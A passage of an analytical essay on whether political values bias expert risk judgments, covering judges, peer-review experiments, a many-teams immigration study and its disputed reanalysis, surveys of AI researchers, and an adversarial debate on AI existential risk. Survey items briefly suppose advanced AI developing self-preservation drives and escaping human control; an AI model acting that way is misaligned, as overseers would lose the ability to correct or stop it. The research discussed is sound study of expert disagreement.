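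The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker, because the researchers randomly varied the legal cases but merely recorded the risk ratings. Judges who rule alike on a statute may therefore disagree about nuclear power because of their priors or values rather than bias.

Even so, the contrast matters for choosing a panel, because emerging technologies often raise questions that cross professional boundaries. A reactor engineer may judge cooling systems very well but have no special skill in predicting how cells respond to low doses of radiation, or whether inspectors will enforce a rule. When the physicists and engineers in Barke and colleagues' survey chose a dose-response curve, they may have been more like judges rating nuclear power than judges interpreting a statute.

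Kahan and colleagues argue from their result that climate scientists and other risk specialists probably acquire a similar resistance to political bias within their own fields. They see this as a reason to doubt claims that cultural values have distorted climate science, but say that a direct study of such scientists would be stronger evidence.

The analogy is least convincing for a new technology. Judges can learn from years of decided cases, but nobody has comparable experience of accidents with a technology that hardly anyone has used. The politically charged detail in each legal problem was also irrelevant, so a trained reader could set it aside. Members of a risk panel often can't do this, because the conclusion they have to reach is itself politically charged.

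Kahan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Redding and Reppucci (1999) showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did correlate with whether they would treat it as decisive in ruling on the death penalty's constitutionality. Kahan and colleagues do not count this correlation as bias, because the constitutional question properly involves values. Deciding whether a technology is "acceptably safe" involves a similar mixture of fact and value, so even unbiased panel members might divide along political lines.

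### How researchers judge other people's studies

Experiments on peer review test scientists on something closer to their own work, and the results are less reassuring. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) summarises two of them. In 1975 Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript comparing the well-being of two groups of students, activists who had occupied a campus building and non-activists. Each reviewer received one of two versions, which differed only in which group had higher well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being among the activists.

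In 2022 Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to assess an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. The researchers rated its design more highly when the study reached a left-liberal conclusion, although the design was the same in every version.

Evaluating research is central to these participants' profession, yet the conclusion still influenced them. Part of the effect on the manuscript may have come from reviewers using their priors to judge whether it contained hidden mistakes, but this is a weaker justification for their ratings of a design they could inspect. Both experiments concerned social questions with an obvious political side, so engineers or toxicologists might behave differently.

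### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Political values may also influence how researchers carry out a study, before reviewers assess it. Borjas and Breznau looked for this influence in a project that Breznau had run with Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke. The project recruited 158 researchers, mainly sociologists and political scientists, who worked in 71 teams of up to three. Every team received the same data and tested the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended the analysis as it thought best.

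Before starting, the researchers stated whether their country should tighten or relax its immigration laws, on a scale from 0 (tighten) to 6 (relax). Nearly half chose 5 or 6. Only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how much public support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth implied a drop of about 7 percentage points or more, and another tenth implied a rise of about 5 or more.

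According to the psychology news site PsyPost, Borjas examined the project's public data and noticed that these estimates correlated with the researchers' opinions. Borjas and Breznau then classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2. In the table, 0.01 means one percentage point of public support. The adjusted column compares each group with the moderate teams, adjusting for discipline, statistical skill, experience and team size.

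| Type of team | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 |

The raw averages of the pro- and anti-immigration teams were only 0.033 apart, but the teams differed more in how often they reported strong results. Negative, statistically significant results made up 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates and 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

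After the adjustments, the gap in average estimates grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008), equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.15, and nearly all the growth came from adjusting for discipline.

Even if the adjusted gap is real, ideology accounts for little of the disagreement. The regression that produced the gap explained about 7% of the variation in the estimates, even with all the adjustments included, so a team's opinion of immigration would have been a poor predictor of any particular result it reported.

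The researchers in the project all used the same data, but nobody could randomly assign their opinions about immigration, so those who favoured stricter laws may have differed from the others in ways the questionnaire did not cover. Some researchers may also have hidden their views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

### Why the regression left out the teams' methods

The project's original analysis, published in 2022, concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. It included the teams' opinions and their statistical methods in the same regression, so in effect it compared teams that had used similar methods. Borjas and Breznau argue that if opinions affect results by leading teams to choose different methods, holding the methods constant hides that effect. Similarly, if being late causes accidents by making people drive faster, comparing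 late and punctual drivers travelling at the same speed would not show it.

In an article for *City Journal*, Borjas and a co-author accept that teams with different opinions reached similar results when they used similar methods, but ask whether ideology led the teams to use different methods. Controlling for specific values in the radiation survey raised a similar problem.

To find out which methods mattered, Borjas and Breznau concentrated on five choices:

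- whether to combine attitudes to several welfare programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for similarities among people surveyed in the same country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include survey data from 2016

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates it produced and treated that average as the result a team could expect. The combinations that anti-immigration teams chose had expected results 0.058 lower than those that pro-immigration teams chose. This is 68% of the full gap of 0.085, which is the basis for the claim that the five choices explain about two-thirds of the difference. When Borjas and Breznau measured ideology by the share of team members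 on each side, the figure was 54%.

This method probably overstates the effect of the five choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. A combination's "expected" result is the average of what the teams using it found, so it includes the effects of every other decision those teams made.

The project also kept no record of the models that teams tried and abandoned. A team may have searched for a result it liked, or stopped looking when one appeared. Either would be motivated reasoning. But another team may have chosen its method before seeing any results, because its members already believed that a sudden arrival of immigrants matters more than the number who have settled. That could be an honest difference in priors.

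Other participants had anonymously reviewed each team's design without seeing its results. On a standardised scale, moderate teams' designs averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams' 0.03 and pro-immigration teams' −0.33. Reviewers may have noticed weaknesses or may have preferred conventional designs. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional model can be more accurate.

### The reanalysis and the authors' reply

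Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link with ideology was a statistical artefact. Their main objection was that four teams, which had contributed 80 estimates and whose results ran against the hypothesis, could not influence the estimated effect of ideology. The regression sorted teams by their mix of disciplines and, in effect, compared teams only within each category, and each of these four teams was alone in its category. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to bring those teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

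They also object that Borjas and Breznau calculated the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the project's original paper. Using the original paper's approach also makes the effect indistinguishable from zero.

A third objection is that a small raw difference became large only after adjustment for discipline. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post quoting the reanalysis at length, explains that statisticians call this pattern suppression and regard it as a warning sign unless it has a good theoretical reason.

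Suppression can be genuine. Suppose that, within each of two disciplines, pro-immigration teams' estimates are 4 points higher than anti-immigration teams', but that sociologists' estimates are 4 points lower than political scientists' among teams with the same view on immigration. If nine out of ten pro-immigration teams are sociologists, compared with one out of ten anti-immigration teams, the raw gap is only 0.8 points. Borjas and Breznau give a general reason for adjusting for discipline, that disciplines differ in both methods and politics. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that this does not explain why discipline should have hidden the effect of ideology in these data.

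Each side supports its case by counting alternative models. Borjas and Breznau tested 883 versions and found an effect in 88%, using a lenient 10% threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl tested 84 and found no effect in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Every version uses the same 71 teams, and each side decided which alternatives were reasonable, so the counts should not be read as results from independent studies.

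In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They say they had already acknowledged their small sample and that nothing in the critique requires them to change their conclusions. In a preprint version, Breznau and Borjas (2026) suggest that the critics may be biased too, pointing out that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one unreliable. But people who recheck studies may choose ones they already doubt, so this record is weak evidence about whether Auspurg and Brüderl are right about the four teams.

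The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses all three papers in a blog post, *The new rule in economics*. He mocks a table in the reply that stars results with a p-value below 0.20, instead of the usual 0.05. He would prefer Borjas and Breznau to say openly that their data are noisy. He also warns against treating an effect as zero just because it is not statistically significant. That warning also applies to the critics' "insignificant" results.

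Whether excluding the four teams was an error depends partly on whether Borjas and Breznau chose their categories deliberately. Either way, the result is fragile, because a conclusion about how ideology affects research should not depend on how analysts classify four of 71 teams. It is also unclear which result each side would have welcomed. A reader commenting on the blog post about the reanalysis points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. Those libertarians would welcome a negative estimate.

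The study therefore does not establish that researchers' politics influenced their estimates, but it does not rule this out either, since nine anti-immigration teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The argument against controlling for methods is sound and does not depend on the disputed numbers. The finding that estimates varied widely also holds, and it may matter more to a risk panel. Competent teams with the same data disagreed even about whether immigration raises or lowers support for welfare. A panel that relies on one team's model of a new technology would not see that kind of disagreement, even if every analyst were politically neutral.

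## What surveys of AI researchers show about politics and perceived risk

Most surveys of AI researchers have asked for predictions, such as when machines will outperform people or how likely a catastrophe is. The most direct evidence on researchers' politics comes from a 2022 survey of AI scientists in the United States, in which conservatives saw somewhat less risk than liberals. Later surveys recorded what AI researchers worry about and how well they know the literature on AI safety, but not their politics. Respondents to all of these surveys answered individually, so the results can't show what they would conclude together as a panel.

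### Ideology among American AI scientists

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao 2022) surveyed scientists at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Bao emailed 29,655 of them in March and April 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2,352 (8%) completed at least four-fifths of the survey. The analysis covers 2,199 people, about half of them computer scientists. Most of the others were engineers or natural and social scientists whose work involved AI.

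Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various consequences, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao averaged the ratings for worsening inequality, giving some people too much power, threatening personal liberties and displacing workers into a risk score. The benefit score combined the ratings for strengthening the US economy, increasing national security, improving health and helping fight terrorism. Respondents also placed themselves on two five-point scales from liberal to conservative. They averaged 2.2 on social issues and 2.6 on economic issues, both on the liberal side of the midpoint.

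The table gives the main regression results in standard deviations. For example, scientists who were one standard deviation more conservative on social issues had risk scores 0.11 standard deviations lower, with the other characteristics held constant. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Social conservatism | −0.11* | 0.10* |
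| Economic conservatism | −0.07* | 0.10* |
| Belief that scientists know what is best for the public | −0.09* | 0.09* |
| Belief that science is the best source of knowledge | −0.03 | 0.22* |
| Attention to political news | 0.16* | −0.03 |
| Attention to science news | 0.07* | 0.06* |
| Age | −0.09* | 0.03 |
| Male | 0.03 | 0.08* |
| Life scientist, not computer scientist | −0.06* | −0.06* |

Conservative AI scientists saw less risk and more benefit than liberal ones, but the difference was small. On the seven-point risk scale, the model predicts a score 0.38 points lower for a scientist who answers 4 on both ideology scales than for one who answers 2 on both. The predicted gap between the most liberal and most conservative answers is 0.76 points, though few respondents were that conservative. All the characteristics together explained about 10% of the variation in perceived risk and 12%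 of the variation in perceived benefit.

Attention to political news predicted perceived risk more strongly than either ideology scale did. Scientists may have learned about AI's social effects from the news, or those already worried about power and inequality may follow politics more closely. If liberals worry about AI partly because they follow political news, holding news attention constant would hide some of ideology's influence, much as controlling for specific values did in the radiation survey.

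Discipline mattered much less than it had in the disputes over radiation and GM crops. Research field and collaboration across disciplines together added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in perceived risk that the model explained, while ideology and the two attitudes to science added 4.6 points. This comparison somewhat favours ideology, because Bao entered ideology into the model first and so credited it with any variation it shared with discipline. All the respondents had published on AI, which may have narrowed the differences between their fields.

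### Four in ten saw both high risks and high benefits

Bao also sorted respondents with latent class analysis, a method that finds groups of people who gave similar patterns of answers. Three groups made up 85% of the sample:

| | Ambivalent | Supportive | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scientists | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| Perceived risks | High | Low | High |
| Perceived benefits | High | High | Low |
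| Social ideology (1 = liberal, 5 = conservative) | 2.18 | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| Economic ideology (same scale) | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.26 |
| Agreement that rules for AI applications are sufficient (1–5) | 2.19 | 2.60 | 1.87 |

All three groups leaned liberal on average, the sceptics most. Scientists who were one point more conservative on both scales had roughly half the odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent. Yet the sceptical and ambivalent groups perceived similarly high risks and differed over how much good AI would do. The ambivalent and supportive groups expected similar benefits but different risks, and ideology did not clearly separate them once Bao held the other characteristics constant. Balancing a panel politically might therefore vary its members' views of AI's benefits more than their views of its risks.

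Bao predicted that scientists with extreme politics would be less likely to see both high risks and high benefits, and considers the result partial support for this. But the model measured ideology on a linear scale from liberal to conservative, and the sample included few strong conservatives. The result may show only that the most liberal scientists were the most sceptical.

The size of the groups depends on the method. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bao, Calice and Brossard classified only 9.5% of the scientists as sceptical in a 2025 journal article, evidently on the same survey. The article classified 28.8% as "ambiguous", meaning that they gave middling ratings, compared with 9% in the dissertation. The change may have come from analysing scientists and the public together, which Bao had recommended for future work. The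 ambivalent share hardly changed, at 40.9%, so it seems more robust than the sceptical share.

### The political slant of the questions

Bao chose consequences that news coverage often mentioned, and some have an obvious political side. Inequality has long concerned the American left, while national security and terrorism are traditional priorities of the right. A liberal and a conservative could therefore score these consequences differently even if they agreed on, for example, how often an AI system makes dangerous errors.

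A different list of risks might have weakened the correlation or reversed it. Bao cites an analysis of American news about facial recognition in 2020, which found that right-leaning outlets mentioned abuses by foreign governments more often, while left-leaning outlets focused on ethical problems such as the misuse of personal data. If the risk score had included surveillance by foreign governments, conservative scientists might have appeared more worried.

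Some of the ratings also combine a prediction with a value judgment. Two scientists could expect the same few companies to control advanced AI and still disagree about whether that gives those companies "too much" power.

None of Bao's questions covered AI systems escaping human control or killing large numbers of people. The correlation with ideology therefore concerns AI's social effects and may not hold for the catastrophes that many AI risk panels consider.

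### Risk and regulation in nanotechnology

Earlier surveys of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, suggest that ideology can affect views on regulation more than estimates of danger. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) report in *Scientists versus Regulators* that previous research had linked nanotechnology scientists' social and political values to their support for regulation.

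In a 2007 survey, 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists answered separate questions about the technology's risks and about regulating academic and commercial research. Economic conservatives supported regulation less, even after controlling for how risky and beneficial each scientist thought the technology was. Social conservatism made no detectable difference. The regression covered only support for regulation, so it does not show whether ideology also predicted the risk ratings.

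Other findings on regulation conflict with this one. According to Bao, *Attitudinal gaps*, a 2016 comparison of experts and the public, found that nanotechnology scientists' support for regulation did not differ across the political spectrum. Among the public, liberals were more likely to support it.

In 2010, Beaudrie and colleagues surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts about the risks of nanotechnology. They compared scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials, scientists who study the health and environmental effects, and officials who assess or manage the risks. Respondents rated the risk in 14 situations, such as the use of nanomaterials in cosmetics and workers' exposure to them. Developers generally saw the least risk and officials the most. Overall, 81% of developers, 66% of health and environmental scientists and 58% of officials thought nanotechnology's benefits outweighed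 its risks.

Beaudrie and colleagues left social and political values out of their final model because these values did not significantly predict perceived risk. But the model already included respondents' preference for precaution, their confidence in markets and voluntary regulation, and how dangerous they considered ten other technologies. Confidence in markets is part of what separates economic conservatives from liberals, so the result does not rule out an influence of ideology. The preference for precaution may be as much a consequence of perceived risk as a cause of it.

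Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011), in *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology*, found that nanotechnology experts' risk judgments drew on trust in scientists, while the public's drew on religious beliefs.

Even where ideology matters, the direction of its effect can vary by technology. Bao cites research on synthetic biology in which socially conservative scientists expected fewer benefits than liberal ones, although their perceptions of risk did not differ. Among AI scientists, conservatives expected more benefits than liberals did.

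### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or other research organisations. The researchers did not measure political ideology, which would have been hard to compare across so many countries.

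One question asked respondents, in their own words, what one thing worried them most about AI. The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning some answers to more than one. These are some of the categories:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
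| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They conclude that researchers mainly see AI as a "normal" technology whose harms come from how people use it. But they counted worries about alignment and control separately, and a system that people cannot control is one of the main ways an existential disaster might happen. Together, the two categories cover 4.0% to 7.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. The upper figure is about the same as the share of researchers who worried most about jobs.

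The question also measured which risks researchers prioritize rather than how likely they think each risk is. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already doing harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, which is compatible with the London result.

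The low response rate adds some uncertainty. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the 4,260 whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of those emailed. If researchers whose main worry was existential risk were twice as likely to take part as others, their true share would be about 1.7%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6%. In either case, existential risk would still have been a minority's main worry in mid-2024. Researchers' priorities may have changed since then as AI has advanced.

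### Gender, employer and beliefs about general AI

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of different groups of respondents, including groups with different beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually refers to AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

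| Groups compared | Main worry | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Bias | 8% | 4% |
| Company researchers and others | Hype | 7% | 4% |
| Company researchers and others | Jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Company and university researchers | Environmental harm | 0% | 2% |
| AGI is inevitable and AGI is not inevitable | Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| AGI is inevitable and AGI is not inevitable | Hype | 2% | 10% |
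| AGI is inevitable and AGI is not inevitable | Privacy | 5% | 2% |

The survey compared many categories of worry across five ways of dividing the sample, so some differences would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. The differences between company researchers and other researchers over hype and the environment are much too strong for chance to be a likely explanation (p = 0.00002). The gap over jobs is smaller, and O'Donovan and colleagues give no p-value for it.

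Company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. But they were about as likely to think that most people don't understand the risks, and 43% of them thought AI companies should need explicit permission before training models on someone's work, compared with 47% of academics.

The division over AGI is the most relevant to disputes about catastrophe. Someone who doubts that AI will ever match human abilities has little reason to fear losing control of it and good reason to complain about hype. This difference in priors about the technology need not have anything to do with politics. Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the division is not simply between cautious people and enthusiasts.

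### AI as a tool or an agent

Field examined these beliefs more closely in a survey of 111 experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people invited. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also recruited AI safety researchers through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which supported the project.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and Field identified two clusters of beliefs in their answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool agreed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

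The two distinct worldviews that Field describes are beliefs about what AI is, not cultural worldviews. They are clusters of statements, and the respondents did not divide neatly into two camps. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The experts also rated how well they knew several AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. For each concept, more than half had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

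Respondents who knew the concepts were less likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but this relationship was weaker (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation).

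### Unfamiliarity, selection or outlook

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching sceptics about AI safety should make them more concerned. Field ran a limited test of this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was not statistically significant.

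This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for knowing a field. Another project arranged eight weeks of debate between opposed camps, which is a more demanding test.

The correlation with familiarity may instead reflect selection, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Field also recruited safety researchers directly, which added a small group who knew the concepts and rejected the tool view. About 25 of the 111 experts knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. As a rough calculation, suppose eight of them were safety researchers who all denied that people can always switch off AI, and the other 17 agreed that they can at the same 41% rate as everyone else. Agreement among the 25 would then be 28%,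 so the safety researchers alone could account for about half the gap between 41% and 15%.

Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than other respondents were, so an engineer could equally argue that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works. As with ecologists and molecular biologists in the GM crop dispute, each group knows more about the subjects that support its own expectations.

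Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that people can always switch off AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This could be motivated reasoning, with enthusiasts dismissing a danger that would count against their hopes. But the correlation could also arise without bias, because anyone who believes that AI is easy to switch off has less reason to delay it. A third possibility is that a broader outlook shapes both what experts believe and what they want.

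Political values may form part of such an outlook. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not AI destroying humanity. A similar distrust of big corporations predicted a precautionary shift among radiation scientists, but it led this respondent away from the fear of extinction. An egalitarian might see catastrophic risk as a distraction from corporate misconduct, or as its ultimate result.

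The survey teams also interpret their results from different starting points. Field, who worked in an AI safety programme, warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study the social side of science and technology, criticise the AI safety field for putting speculative long-term risks ahead of present harms, and call their 3% figure a corrective. These starting points don't make either interpretation wrong, but each team chose questions that made its own concern easier to find. Field tested experts on AI safety vocabulary, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single main worry.

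Selection probably explains much of the link between familiarity and concern, and beliefs about whether AI will become a powerful agent seem to matter more than a researcher's employer. Whether politics influences those beliefs is unknown, because Bao measured ideology but did not ask about catastrophe, and Field and the London team, who did ask about it, reported no measure of ideology.

### Partisanship over AI among the American public

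Americans' opinions of AI scientists depend much less on politics than their opinions of climate scientists do. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel of US adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought these scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, political ideology explained 2% to 7% of the variation in perceptions of AI, compared with 31% for climate science and 17% to 20% for science in general.

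These figures describe attitudes to scientists and their work, so people could still divide by party over how to regulate AI companies. They also end in 2025, so they would not show any later polarisation.

The public and AI scientists had similar views of the social risks that Bao measured. American adults surveyed in 2020 gave average ratings of 4.3 for AI worsening inequality and 5.1 for AI displacing workers. Two years later, scientists using the same seven-point scale gave averages of 4.5 and 5.0. The two groups differed much more about benefits. For example, the average rating for AI strengthening the economy was 3.7 among the public and 5.2 among scientists.

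If the parties took opposing positions on AI, experts might follow them, since scientists read political news too. In Bao's survey, scientists who paid more attention to political news perceived more risk. A profession that leans liberal could also look partisan if liberals in general adopted one side of the debate, even if no scientist had changed an estimate. Researchers might then speak less openly, or critics might dismiss their warnings as political.

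As with the judges in Kahan and colleagues' experiment, professional training might protect AI researchers from political bias mainly within their own work. They might resist it when testing whether a model follows instructions, but be more prone to it when predicting whether companies will act responsibly or governments will regulate them well. Estimating catastrophic risk from AI usually requires both kinds of judgment.

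## Eight weeks of debate between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts

Field's experiment with short readings did little to change experts' opinions of AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried a much more intensive approach, paying people who strongly disagreed about AI to debate one another for eight weeks. Because the participants worked together, the project was closer to a sitting panel than the surveys were, but they gave separate estimates and did not have to agree on a joint conclusion.

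### The gap that appeared in 2022

The debate followed a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They estimated the risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

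The median AI specialist estimated a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster estimated 2.13% and 0.38%. Specialists gave higher estimates for the other extinction risks too, but the difference was much larger for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future.

Participants had four months to discuss their estimates and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This fits both their explanation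 and an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this explanation.

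### How the institute organised the debate

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, the method that Bowes and colleagues used to study political rigidity. They recruited 11 "skeptics" from the 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, referred concerned participants, as did people in the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

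The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups does not show how far apart experts are in general.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Skeptics also had more to study, as the organisers asked them to read a series of essays on the dangers of AI and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The project was therefore a better test of whether arguments could persuade skeptics than of whether they could reassure concerned experts.

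Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all the questions were about events before the end of 2030.

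### Estimates before and after

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy.

| Estimate | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
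| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six might have done so without any debate, because they attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, which had become major news after the release of GPT-4 that March.

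The skeptics' initial median was 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and the concerned experts' was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule, a skeptic at 0.1% would move to 25% only after seeing evidence 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Five independent studies that each tripled the odds would not be enough. The debate supplied many arguments but little new evidence, and participants had few reasons to treat the other side's opinion as evidence.

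### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The participants might have misunderstood one another, expected different events before 2030, expected different events in the longer term, or held different worldviews that went beyond AI.

They found little support for the first. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of their opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents wrote. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for lower estimates, and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend as a reason for higher ones. However, the organisers judged the match themselves, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

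This is evidence against Field's suggestion that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But these skeptics were unusually hard to persuade, because the organisers had chosen people who still gave low estimates in the 2022 tournament. Eight weeks of study might have more effect on an AI researcher who had never thought about the question.

Adversarial collaborations often leave participants' opinions largely unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars questioned described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Collaborators have an advantage when they can run an experiment. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about how readily people notice members of minority groups. Jointly designed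 experiments brought the two camps' confidence closer together. The AI participants could not run an experiment on outcomes in 2100, so they looked for events before then that could serve as a substitute.

### How to calculate the value of a crux

A good crux has to meet two conditions. Its answer must be uncertain, and it must make a difference to the main estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these in a score called the value of information:

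value of information = P(yes) × shift if yes + P(no) × shift if no

The shift measures how far an answer would move someone from their present estimate, *q*, to a new one, *p*. It is calculated on a logarithmic scale, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than its tiny size in percentage points would suggest:

shift = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

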